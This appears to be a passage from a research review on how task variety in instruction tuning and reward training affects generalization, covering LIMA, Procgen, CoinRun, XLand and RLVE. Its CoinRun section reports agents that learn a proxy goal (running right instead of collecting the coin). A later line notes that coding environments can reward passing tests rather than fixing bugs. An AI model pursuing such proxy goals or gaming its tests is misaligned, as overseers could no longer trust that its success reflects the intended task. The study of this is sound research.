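Models trained and tested with simplified definitions did almost as well as models with the originals. Misleading examples in training made almost no difference when models had at most 50 training examples per task. With 200 or more, correct examples gave a slight advantage. With either change, ROUGE-L rose from 22 before tuning to about 46. The 3-billion-parameter version of T0 scored 60.7 with simplified prompts and 61.9 with the originals. Wei and colleagues had found that FLAN did worse when instructions were removed from its training. Kung and Peng think definitions help mainly by listing the possible answers.

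Before tuning, only 27% of the model's answers to classification questions were valid labels, and 12.8% were correct. After training on one example per task, 97% were valid and 43% were correct. Picking a valid label at random would score 42.6%, so nearly all of this initial gain in accuracy could come from learning which answers are allowed. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%. Familiarity with the labels cannot explain the last nine points, because almost every answer was already a valid label after one example per task.

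The same analysis shows that part of T0's low score on Super-NaturalInstructions came from the form of its answers rather than a lack of ability. Only about 65% of its classification answers were valid labels. When Kung and Peng restricted it to valid labels, its accuracy rose from 34% to 51%, above the 47% that a small Tk-Instruct model reached under the same restriction.

The experiments are weaker evidence that models ignore instructions. The models without definitions still had two worked examples in the prompt, from which they could often infer the task, and the models with misleading examples still had the definition. Removing one source of information has little effect if the other is enough. Misleading examples did lower scores when they appeared at test time, so the models were using them. Kung and Peng also kept the number of tasks fixed, so their results do not directly explain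 why adding tasks helps.

*How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (Gan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes other ways the answer format can distort measurements. The researchers trained models on one task at a time in one of four formats and tested them in all four. In an extreme case, training on an entailment task in one format raised accuracy by 41 to 46 points in that format and by almost nothing in the others. Gains failed to transfer like this in 20 of the 70 combinations of task, format and model in which training helped by at least ten points. Gan and colleagues conclude that the model stores a skill relative to its training format. But changing the format alone moved an untuned model's accuracy by as much as 70 points on one set of science questions, so some of these gains may come simply from learning to answer in an awkward format.

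### A thousand examples, or no instructions at all

A more general version of the idea that tuning mostly teaches answer formats is that pretraining supplies the abilities and tuning draws them out. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this the superficial alignment hypothesis and propose that later training mainly teaches the model which formats to use with people. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 selected prompts and answers, 50 of them from Super-NaturalInstructions. On 300 test prompts, people judged the tuned model's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of the same LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 examples.

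LIMA could hold a conversation despite having none in its training data, and the researchers themselves graded 45% of its replies as excellent. Adding 30 conversations to the training set raised this to 76%. Thirty examples are probably too few to teach conversation to a model that did not already have most of the ability.

More varied training data still helped. A 7-billion-parameter model did better when trained on 2,000 answers to varied questions from the Stack Exchange forums than on 2,000 well-written how-to articles. Using up to sixteen times as much Stack Exchange data gave no improvement. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the two sources may differ in more than variety.

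Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, removed even more. They trained on LIMA's answers with every instruction replaced by an empty string, so the model never saw which question an answer belonged to. They also trained models on a single narrow kind of text. A language model then compared each model's answers to general requests with those of a normally tuned version, where 50% would mean equal quality:

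| Training data | Llama-2-7B wins | OLMo-7B wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA answers without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Mathematics word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only to write poems gave a sensible answer when asked how American states got their names. The model trained on mathematics also answered sensibly, though it often ended with four hash signs and a number, the format that marks the solution in its training problems. The model trained on chess was the exception and answered nearly everything with a chess game.

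The untuned models already connected questions with answers. Llama-2-7B gave the right answer a higher probability than an answer to some other question 80.4% of the time before tuning and 77.4% afterwards. But before tuning, it lacked a tendency to produce answers. Hewitt and colleagues partly supplied that tendency with three handwritten rules that adjust the model's probabilities as it writes. The rules make stopping more likely as the text gets longer, discourage repetition, and raise or lower the probability of 15 particular words. With these rules and without any tuning, the model won 24.4% of comparisons.

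Llama-2's pretraining data may have included instructions, which would make the results less surprising. But OLMo behaved much the same, and its developers did not intentionally include any. A three-rule program matches the best of the narrow datasets, which suggests that it is easy to get a model to give basic answers. This does not show how well the model can do difficult work.

The speed of the change fits this picture. He, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *The Right Time Matters*, tested Llama-2-7B at short intervals while tuning it on Super-NaturalInstructions. Scores on unseen tasks rose from about 15 to over 35 in the first ten updates, which used 160 examples and so covered at most 160 of the 746 training tasks. In the paper's later experiments, the loss on unseen tasks fell faster and further when training began with the examples most similar to the test set than when it began with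 the least similar ones. Adding tasks might therefore also help because a larger collection is more likely to contain something close to any given test task. Scores could then rise with the number of tasks even if the model only generalized to tasks similar to those it was trained on. The evidence comes from a few runs with one model, and most of it is about loss rather than correct answers.

### What tuning adds to a pretrained model

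The strongest reply to the superficial alignment hypothesis is that its supporters mostly measured preference rather than ability. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of new GSM8K problems and the GSM8K model solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, judging the two models' answers, preferred the LIMA model's 84.4% of the time. Preference tests like those in *LIMA* and Hewitt and colleagues' work can therefore miss large differences in ability.

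Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew to thousands. Accuracy followed a power law in the number of examples, with no sign of the early plateau the hypothesis suggests.

Improvement with more data does not by itself show that the ability is new, because drawing out an existing ability might also take many examples. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turn the dispute into a question of quantity. They ask how much information one has to add to a model with weights $\theta$ to reach a score $\delta$ on a task $T$, and define this as the length of the shortest program $P$ that does so with access to the model:

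$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

The program might contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of new weights. Nobody can compute the shortest program's length, but any program that works gives an upper limit. None of the three pretrained models scored above 30% on GSM8K unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A few sentences' worth of information cannot contain a method for solving school mathematics, so nearly all of the ability must have been in the model already. The gain from 14.7% to 46.5% in the earlier comparison may likewise come largely from better access to ability the model already had.

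On GSM8K, however, the best score that Vergara-Browne and colleagues could get from the pretrained version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was 58.4%, and reaching that plateau took a program of about six gigabytes. The version its developers had trained further scored 82.8%. That further training included GSM8K's practice problems, so the extra 24 points are no evidence of transfer to new tasks, but they suggest that later training can add to what pretraining provides. Researchers have a similar dispute about whether training with rewards creates abilities or selects among existing ones.

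The best evidence that adding different tasks teaches a model more than answer format comes from Iyer and colleagues' results with five solved examples in the prompt. The examples already showed the model what an answer should look like, but training on more tasks raised the average score on new categories by about eleven points. The model could have learned a more general procedure or learned to use the examples better, or some training tasks could have resembled the test.

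## Game-playing agents: Procgen, CoinRun and XLand

Before reward-driven training spread to language models, researchers studied how variety in training affects agents that play video games. These agents begin as networks with random weights and no pretraining, so training cannot merely draw out abilities they already had. They therefore give clearer evidence of what can be learned from variety, but that evidence is harder to apply to language models, which have learned a great deal before they receive any reward.

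### New levels of sixteen games

By 2019, agents had done well on Atari games for years, but they trained and were scored on nearly identical screens, so a high score could come from memorizing which button to press when. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple games designed to separate memory from skill. A program generates each game's levels, choosing the layout, graphics, and where and when enemies appear. The agent sees a small colour image and picks one of 15 actions.

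For each game, the researchers made training sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels and trained a separate agent on each set. Every agent trained for 200 million time steps, so an agent with 100 levels got about two million steps per level, and one with 100,000 levels got about 2,000. As in Iyer and colleagues' instruction-tuning experiments, adding variety did not increase the total amount of training.

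In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. With 500 levels, the number Cobbe and colleagues recommend for comparing methods, the gap was still large in most games.

In many games, scores on the training levels also rose as the training set grew past a certain size. In supervised learning, training scores usually fall as the set grows, because a larger set is harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues think the levels act as a curriculum, with what the agent learns on some levels helping it on others. This makes sense for training with rewards, since an agent learns nothing from a level it never finishes and has to pick up the skills on easier ones.

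In another experiment, the agents played the levels in a fixed order, reaching each level only after completing the one before, much as in the older Atari benchmark. Their training scores showed steady progress, and in most games they became competent at the first several levels. But when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the same agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

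All of these tests use new levels of the game the agent was trained on. Each agent played only one of the 16 games, so the results do not show whether learning one game helps with another, or whether an agent trained on fifteen could play the sixteenth. In Iyer and colleagues' terms, the levels are new instances of a familiar dataset. The 10,000 levels are more like Wang and colleagues' examples per task, of which 64 were enough, than their tasks. Even that comparison is loose, since Wang and colleagues' model was pretrained on a large part of the web. The 10,000 figure is therefore not an estimate of how many environments a language model needs.

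### The moved coin

In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the agent starts at the left of the level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth ten points and is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, then moved it to random places the agent could reach. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one the reward was meant to teach.

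A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports training an agent on 100,000 levels, ten times the number that closed the gap in Procgen. The agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but the coin often lies on the way to the end, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference may be because the trained agent is better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

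More levels of the same kind could not have fixed this. Let $R_{\text{coin}}(\ell,\pi)$ be the reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on level $\ell$ for getting the coin, and $R_{\text{end}}(\ell,\pi)$ the reward it would earn for reaching the end. If the coin is always at the end, then for practical purposes

$$R_{\text{coin}}(\ell,\pi) = R_{\text{end}}(\ell,\pi)$$

on every training level, so the averages are equal too, whether there are a hundred levels or a million. The reward gives the agent no reason to prefer one goal to the other. Which one it learns depends on which is easier for the network, and in CoinRun that was apparently moving right. The levels varied enormously in layout, enemies and graphics, but none of that variation bears on the choice between the two goals.

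Surprisingly little of the right variation was needed to change the result. When Langosco and colleagues trained further agents with the coin placed at random in 2% of the levels, the agents missed the moved coin much less often, and higher percentages helped more. The incentive was small, though it consistently favoured going for the coin. If an agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it about 55% of the time, it misses the coin in 45% of the randomised levels and so loses roughly 0.02 × 0.45, or 0.9%, of its total reward.

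In a replication of the CoinRun experiment, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level could collect coins anywhere.

Neither number is a general rule, because other games needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agents still went to the corner. Placing the cheese at random within a small region around the corner during training helped somewhat, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, since the corner no longer reliably showed where the cheese was.

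In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line, and the test offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had made colour more important than shape, so the preference must come from the network or the training method. Training an agent to collect lines regardless of colour would have required lines of several colours.

In the fourth experiment, the two goals only partly coincided. The agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless.

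Even the claim that these agents learned to reach the end is only a guess, because in CoinRun the agent could have learned either to reach the wall at the end or just to move right. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the agent could walk through, and it kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. Yet the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same training.

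Later work has looked for ways around the problem. *CoinRun* reports that an agent generalized correctly after it continued learning, without rewards, on levels with moved coins. However, this agent had seen the variation that the original agents lacked. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) changes the training objective instead. Regret is the difference between the best achievable score on a level and the agent's own score. Ordinary training maximizes the average reward, so a few unusual levels have little effect, while minimax regret training minimizes the agent's largest regret on any level. A rare level with a moved coin would then matter a great deal, but the training set would still have to include one.

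The same reasoning applies to language-model environments. If passing the tests and fixing the bug coincide in each of ten thousand coding tasks, training on all of them does no more to favor one goal over the other than training on a single task.

### XLand: new games in a familiar world

An agent that is told to achieve something different each time can't succeed by always running to the same place. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind trained agents of this kind in XLand, a simulated 3D space with ramps, platforms and coloured objects. Up to three players can move around, carry things, and briefly freeze objects or remove them from play. The agent sees the world from its own position and gets a description of its goal.

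Each goal combines simple statements about the world, such as whether one thing is near, on, holding or seeing another. One example is

$$g = (\phi_1 \wedge \phi_2) \vee (\phi_2 \wedge \phi_3 \wedge \phi_4),$$

where $\phi_1$ means that the player is holding a purple sphere, $\phi_2$ that it is near a yellow sphere, $\phi_3$ that it sees an opponent, and $\phi_4$ that the opponent isn't holding the yellow sphere. The player scores a point for every time step in which either bracket is true, out of 900 steps in two minutes. The score drives training, but the agent never sees it and has to judge from the image whether it has reached its goal.

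In XLand, a game is a set of goals, one for each player, and a task is a game in a particular world with particular other players. About 200 basic statements can be combined to make more than $10^{37}$ two-player games. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reports that each final agent played roughly 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million tasks, over 200 billion training steps.

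The benefit of such a large variety of tasks depended heavily on choosing which ones to practise, because most random tasks are too hard or too easy to teach the agent anything. Stooke and colleagues therefore tried each candidate task ten times before using it. They kept it only if the agent rarely got a high score, the agent reliably beat a player that acted at random, and the random player did badly. When they removed only this filter, performance on the agent's weaker test games fell by about 65%.

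The automatically generated test set had 1,678 combinations of world and game, each with seven sets of other players. The final agent earned some reward in 95% of these tasks, and the rest were impossible even for a person. But an agent could earn some reward by reaching the goal for just one of 900 time steps, which might happen by accident. The agent's median score was 112% of a reference score based on the best mixture of players the researchers had trained, so this percentage does not measure how close the agent came to perfect play.

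The researchers also designed 42 tasks by hand, many of them unlike anything training was likely to produce, and kept them all out of training. The agent averaged 585 points out of 900 and earned some reward in 36 of them. Several of the six failures were close relatives of tasks in which it succeeded:

| Hand-made task | Any reward? |
|---|---|
| Find a cube in a complex world | Yes |
| Find a cube that is visible but has no direct route to it | No |
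| Reach an object across a gap in the floor | Yes |
| Reach an object across a bigger gap | No |
| Keep sight of a hiding player | Yes |
| Lead a player that follows the agent onto a coloured floor | No |
| Use objects to climb to a higher floor | No |

The agent's behavior looks quite flexible in some of its successes. In one task, it had to place a purple cube near both a black and a yellow cube while keeping the black and yellow ones apart. It pushed the three cubes together, looked at them, and rearranged them repeatedly for most of a minute, stopping when it happened on the right order. In another task, it had to keep a sphere from rolling to the bottom of a slope without holding it. An earlier agent repeatedly lifted the sphere and dropped it, scoring while it fell. The final agent threw it up the slope and blocked it with its body.

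Most of the agent's failures involved situations excluded from training. The agent could never get permanently trapped in training worlds, and when a test world had a chasm with no way out, it fell in. It also failed to lead a player that was set to follow it to the right floor. It could not see the other player's goal, so it would have had to experiment to discover that the player would follow, and it did not.

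It is harder to judge how new the successful games were. The agent had never played hide and seek, but it had played games in which its goal was to see another player who had a different goal. In an online discussion headed *DeepMind*, one commenter argued that the achievement depends on what was new in the test tasks and what training had repeated "a zillion times". The objects, controls and physics were always the same, and the test games combined familiar statements in new ways. But a new combination can require new behaviour, so these games differ more from the training games than one CoinRun level does from another. They resemble the unseen rules in Zhang and colleagues' string experiments, which were also new combinations of familiar parts.

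One experiment shows that the XLand agent used the goals it was given. Stooke and colleagues changed the goal partway through 500 simple tasks, which never happened in training. The agent scored almost as well on the second goal as when it had that goal from the start. A fixed habit like running right could not produce this result. For goals that XLand can express, training on many games therefore taught something closer to a general ability to follow goals than the CoinRun agents had learned, although the test used only goals made of a single statement. We discuss later how far one can infer goals from behaviour like this.

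The most striking claim was that the agents had learned to use tools. In a world with no ramp to the upper floor, a kind of world that could not occur in training, an agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab in place and walked up. The forum post *Did they or didn't they learn tool use* asks whether this was cherry-picked, because the videos show agents climbing with objects while the paper's list of tasks gives zero reward for "Tool Use Climb 1". From other parts of the paper, the post tentatively concludes that the agent can sometimes build one ramp but fails when it needs several. That fits the reported failures but doesn't explain the zero, since the task's description does not mention several ramps. DeepMind acknowledges that the behaviours "often appear to be accidental" but notes that they occur consistently.

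Training on many games also made further training faster, a benefit that a test without further training doesn't measure. On a selection of the hand-made tasks, the agent began at 39% of the maximum score and reached 77% after 30 more minutes of training on each one. New agents trained for the same 30 minutes reached 9% and usually earned nothing. The agent even learned to lead the player following it to the right floor.

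People compared XLand to language models almost immediately. In the discussion headed *DeepMind*, another commenter called the agents "the GPT-1 of agent AGI", meaning an early step towards agents with general intelligence, and expected them to improve with size and more varied environments. Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner, in *Proposal*, are more cautious, because a language model trains on the same language that people will later use it for, while XLand is far from any real-world task. They ask how confidently anyone could have extrapolated from GPT-3 if it had trained only on sentences in basic English that begin with a subject. They propose measuring how much computing is needed to reach a given level of generalization as the size of the worlds, the range of games, the set of available actions or the number of players grows.

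The XLand work had not provided such a measurement. Stooke and colleagues did not train otherwise identical agents on, say, 7,000 and 700,000 games, so their results show what an agent with very varied training can do but not how much of that ability came from the number of games. A commenter on the proposal asks for the "exchange rate" between the number of different problems and the amount of practice on each. Wang and colleagues partly answered this for instruction tuning by plotting separate curves for tasks and examples, but nothing comparable existed for games.

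### AdA and the size of the task pool

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) made the first such comparison in XLand. Its agent, AdA, played a version in which objects could react with each other. For example, when a yellow sphere was near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube appear. AdA often could not see these rules, so it had to discover them.

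AdA kept its memory between attempts at the same task. In training, it had one to six attempts per task. Its weights did not change during a test, so any improvement had to come from memory. With more attempts, AdA scored higher on over 80% of the test tasks. In a typical case, it tried different combinations of objects until it found one that worked, then repeated it more efficiently.

To test the effect of variety, the researchers trained agents on two pools of tasks:

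| | Smaller pool | Larger pool |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 4,000 | 50,000 |
| Games | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Tasks (worlds × games) | 200 million | 25 billion |

Agents trained on the larger pool of tasks scored higher on unseen tasks than agents of the same size trained on the smaller pool. The gain was greater for the larger of two networks, and greater at the 20th percentile of test scores than at the median. Bauer and colleagues suggest that large networks are especially likely to overfit a small pool. These results are direct evidence that task variety helps under rewards. The larger network's greater gain is similar to Longpre and colleagues' finding that larger T5 models kept benefiting from extra tasks for longer.

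It is much weaker evidence about how the gains continue, because two points cannot distinguish a log-linear curve from one that is about to level off. The number of worlds and the number of games also increased together, so the extra benefit could have come mostly from new landscapes, as in Procgen, and only slightly from new games. The figure of 25 billion is the product of those two numbers, and an agent that has seen every world and every game separately may find little new in most of the combinations. The test tasks for this comparison came from the same generator as the training tasks. The researchers used one training run for each setting because they had seen little variation between runs.

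The difficulty of the tasks mattered as well as their number. Bauer and colleagues also compared two pools of equal size, one with simpler tasks, and found that simpler tasks could limit how much a larger network helped. As in the first XLand experiments, agents did far better when trained on tasks at the edge of their ability than on tasks chosen at random.

The 30 hand-made single-player tasks were a harder test. AdA and human players both improved over repeated attempts, at about the same rate, though the people reported a lag in the controls that may have lowered their scores. AdA could do some tasks that the people could not, probably because those tasks demanded precise control. But AdA failed a task that people could do, called Spacer Tool, in which the player has to use one object to move another. Bauer and colleagues note that such situations are extremely rare among XLand's billions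 of tasks. They also let AdA watch a person's demonstration before its own attempt. This worked remarkably well on some tasks, but it could not make up for what was missing from the training tasks.

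## Reasoning puzzles: RLVE trains on 1 to 256 environments

RLVE is much closer to the instruction-tuning experiments than XLand was. Zeng and colleagues started from pretrained language models, rewarded them for solving text puzzles, and varied the number of puzzle types from 1 to 256.

RLVE introduces 400 hand-written environments, drawn from programming contests, mathematical operations, classical algorithms and logic puzzles. The model has to work out every answer in writing without running code, although the environment can run code. In one environment, the generator creates a function and differentiates it, and the model has to find a function with that derivative. As with Sudoku, checking an answer is much easier than finding one, because the verifier only has to differentiate the model's answer and compare the result with the given derivative.

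### Sorting longer and longer lists

The sorting environment has the template, generator and verifier described earlier, plus a difficulty level $d$ that sets the length of the list. The length $N$ is roughly

$$N \approx 3 \times 1.1^{d},$$

which gives about three numbers at level 0, eight at level 10 and twenty at level 20. The verifier returns −1 for an answer it can't read and −0.5 for a list of the wrong length. Otherwise the reward is $(x/N)^{10}$, where $x$ is the number of positions that are right. Swapping two numbers in a list of ten leaves eight positions right and earns $0.8^{10}$, or about 0.11, so a nearly correct list gets a little credit.

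The difficulty adapts to the model as it learns:

1. Training begins at level 0, with the model making 16 attempts at each problem.
2. The program keeps count of how many attempts at the hardest open level are correct.
3. After at least 128 such attempts, it checks the accuracy. If 90% or more were correct, it opens the next level. Either way, the count starts again from zero.
4. New problems come equally from the open levels, of which there are at most four. When level 4 opens, level 0 closes.

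Each environment has its own difficulty range, so a model can be sorting long lists while it is still on the easiest Sudoku grids. The ranges are meant to avoid problems that the model always solves or always fails.

To test the effect of difficulty, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a pretrained model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters, separately on sorting and on multiplication. With difficulty fixed at levels 0 to 1, the model mastered all the problems and stopped improving. With levels 0 to 100, few of the problems were useful for training. By the formula, a level-100 list would have around 41,000 numbers, far more than the model could write within its 8,192-token limit. Adaptive difficulty did about as well as a fixed range of 0 to 20, or better, even though the test on the training puzzle used that same range.

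A fixed range of difficulty levels that suits one environment may not suit another. After 400 updates on 256 environments, the hardest open level varied from 0 to 12 across environments. Training with levels 0 to 20 in every environment gave worse results than adaptive difficulty for all four models tested.

A simpler version of the idea also worked in *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), a library of more than 100 puzzle generators. A model learning to spell words backwards started with three-letter words and got longer ones once its performance passed 70%. It learned faster than a model that saw all lengths from the start, and ended up better even on the longest words.

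Writing environments by hand is slow. Zeng and colleagues tried having language models build them, but the environments often had ambiguous instructions or unreliable verifiers. *SCALER*, by Xu, Xiao and colleagues, automates the work by converting existing programming problems into environments with adjustable difficulty. This makes large numbers of environments easier to build, though they all come from one kind of source.

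### From one environment to 256

For the main test, Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 of the 400 environments at random and generated 50 problems from each, 2,500 in all, at levels 0 to 4. They then trained on four sets of environments, each containing the one before:

| Environments in training | What the set adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Multiplication |
| 4 | Division, sorting and a number game named after Euclid |
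| 16 | Twelve more, including shortest paths, logical satisfiability and reading a grid in a spiral |
| 256 | 240 more |

They repeated this with four starting models: Qwen2.5-7B-Base and three closely related models with 1.5 billion parameters each. Of the smaller models, R1-Distill was trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and DeepScaleR and ProRL are versions of R1-Distill that had already received reward training.

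Training on more environments consistently raised accuracy on the held-out environments for all four models. This is the clearest evidence so far that the first claim in the analogy holds for language models: training on more kinds of task raises scores on tasks left out of training under rewards too. An earlier project, InternBootcamp, also found that more environments helped, but Zeng and colleagues point out that its tests did not guarantee that the test environments were new to the model.

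The multiplication environment alone can generate unlimited problems, so a larger supply of problems can't explain the gain. The training set-up was the same for every set of environments, with 128 problems per update, so 400 updates use 51,200 problems. A model with one environment gets all of them from multiplication, while a model with 256 gets about 200 from each. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the variety of problems matters more than the number. They compare this to Super-NaturalInstructions, where scores stopped rising at 64 examples per task but kept rising with the number of tasks. They also cite Procgen, a weaker parallel because it varied only the levels within each game.

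The comparison with Super-NaturalInstructions is fair for the direction of the effect but much less informative about the shape of the curve. RLVE tests 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, so the last gap spans four doublings, twice as many as either earlier gap. Scores could have risen steadily between 16 and 256 environments or levelled off at 60, and the final result would look the same.

The design also does not separate the number of environments from the choice of environments. Every model went through the same sequence, beginning with multiplication. Three of the first four environments are about arithmetic or number games, while many of the test puzzles involve graphs, grids or counting arrangements. Training on four well-chosen environments might have produced a much better model than these four did. Wang and colleagues chose their instruction-tuning tasks at random, which makes their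 curve easier to interpret.

Some of the improvement may also come from practice with answer formats, as it did in instruction tuning. One environment requires a single number, another a list separated by spaces, and another a whole grid, so a model trained on 256 environments has practised far more formats. This explanation is most plausible for Qwen2.5-7B-Base, which had no training in answering questions before the experiment. It is less convincing for ProRL, which had already been trained on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic and following instructions.

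### Puzzles with close relatives in training

The random split left some very similar puzzles on either side:

| Held-out environment | Environment in the training set of 256 |
|---|---|
| SkyscraperPuzzle | SkyscraperSumPuzzle |
| CountdownClose | CountdownEqual |
| DoubleStackSorting | SingleStackSorting |
| SubsetSumSequence | SubsetSum |
| SubgraphIsomorphism | GraphIsomorphism |

In the two Countdown puzzles, for example, the model must combine numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, exactly in one and as closely as possible in the other. Much of what a model learns from the first should carry over to the second. Under the rule Wei and colleagues used for FLAN, puzzles this similar would have been in one cluster, and training would have included neither.

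All five training environments in the table are among the 240 added when the training set grew from 16 to 256. That step therefore added both variety and environments closely related to the test puzzles. The closely related environments might explain part of the improvement, as He and colleagues' results suggested for instruction tuning.

Puzzles with similar names don't always have similar solutions, and other held-out puzzles, such as measuring out water with jugs, have no obvious counterpart in training. It would be useful to know whether the gains were concentrated in the puzzles with counterparts. A stronger test would remove the counterparts from the set of 256 and train again. If the model still clearly beat the one trained on 16, it would have learned something that carries over between quite different puzzles.

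### Mathematics and coding after 400 environments

Zeng and colleagues also trained on all 400 environments and tested the results on six benchmarks from outside the collection. Four are sets of competition-style mathematics problems, BBEH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. None of the environments was built to resemble them. Zeng and colleagues give these scores for two starting models:

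| Benchmark | ProRL before | ProRL after | OpenThinker3 before | OpenThinker3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.9 | 56.5 | 54.3 | 58.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 34.0 | 39.8 | 42.0 | 49.9 |
| OMEGA-500 | 24.2 | 27.8 | 25.2 | 29.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 57.9 | 60.6 | 56.9 | 62.7 |
| BBEH | 7.3 | 9.1 | 4.0 | 7.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.9 | 27.5 | 28.2 | 34.1 |

ProRL's developers had already trained it with rewards for over 20,000 H100 GPU hours, until it had more or less stopped improving. About 1,100 more hours of training with RLVE raised its scores by 3.37 points on average. Continuing the original training for 3,600 hours instead added only 0.49 points.

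Scores rose on every benchmark, though the two AIME contests account for just over half of the average gain. These gains are also good evidence that training on artificial puzzles can help with mathematics and code problems that look nothing like them.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the number of environments. One run continued on problems the model had already exhausted, while the other got new problems that adjusted to the model's level. A different team had also carried out the run on the old problems. Any fresh supply of suitably difficult problems might have restarted progress. Measuring the effect of variety would take a third run with adaptive difficulty on, say, 16 environments, tested on the same six benchmarks.

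OpenThinker3, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, allows a somewhat better comparison because it had learned from worked solutions but never from rewards. Zeng and colleagues trained one copy on the 400 environments and another on DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems, with the same set-up and number of updates. The copy trained on the environments scored about two points higher on average. It did better on programming and general reasoning, as one would expect, but also on the mathematics benchmarks OMEGA-500 and OlympiadBench. The two sources also differ in subject and in whether the difficulty adapts, so the two-point gap can't be credited to variety alone.

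### Transfer between kinds of puzzle

If reward training only helped with close relatives of the training puzzles, training on one category should do little for the others. Stojanovski and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on one Reasoning Gym category at a time. These are some of the scores on other categories, in percent:

| Training category | Test category | Before | After |
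|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8 | 52.9 |
| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8 | 23.2 |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8 | 45.6 |
| Logic | Cognition | 11.6 | 24.9 |
| Logic | Games | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| Algebra | ARC (visual patterns written as text) | 6.5 | 4.2 |

Stojanovski and colleagues report 16 of the 29 possible pairings of this kind. Scores rose in 13 and fell slightly in three, two of them on ARC. Some gains are very large for a model that was not trained on the category.

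Oddly, the model trained on games soon stopped improving at them, yet its algebra score nearly doubled. The games may have taught it to keep track of constraints, as the researchers suggest. But it's also possible that any reward training would have taught this model to reason for longer, check its work or state its answer in a readable form. Its starting score in geometry was 0.8%, which could partly reflect simple problems with the answer format. The scores exclude the separate reward for correct formatting, but a verifier would presumably still reject a right answer that it couldn't parse. If the second explanation is correct, the transfer is still real, but the choice of training category matters less than it seems.

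The benefit also depended heavily on the starting model. After training on Reasoning Gym's algebra, arithmetic and geometry, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct went from 48.5 to 58.2 on MATH, a standard set of competition problems. Meta's similarly sized Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct trained somewhat longer but went only from 45.1 to 46.2, a gain hardly larger than the margin of error. Both models gained half a point on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems.

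### Ten optimization tasks instead of three

Transfer from one category to another does not show that training on more categories improves transfer. In *Forge*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) varied the number of training tasks and tested on general benchmarks. Their ten tasks are NP-hard optimization problems, which have no known fast method for finding the best solution. They include planning the shortest tour of a set of cities, scheduling meetings, and packing the most valuable items into a bag. A valid solution receives a higher reward the closer it comes to one found by an ordinary heuristic program.

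The researchers trained a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and averaged its scores on five benchmarks in logic, mathematics, science and following instructions:

| Training tasks | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.4 |
| 3 | 53.0 |
| 5 | 52.9 |
| 7 | 53.1 |
| 10 | 53.6 |

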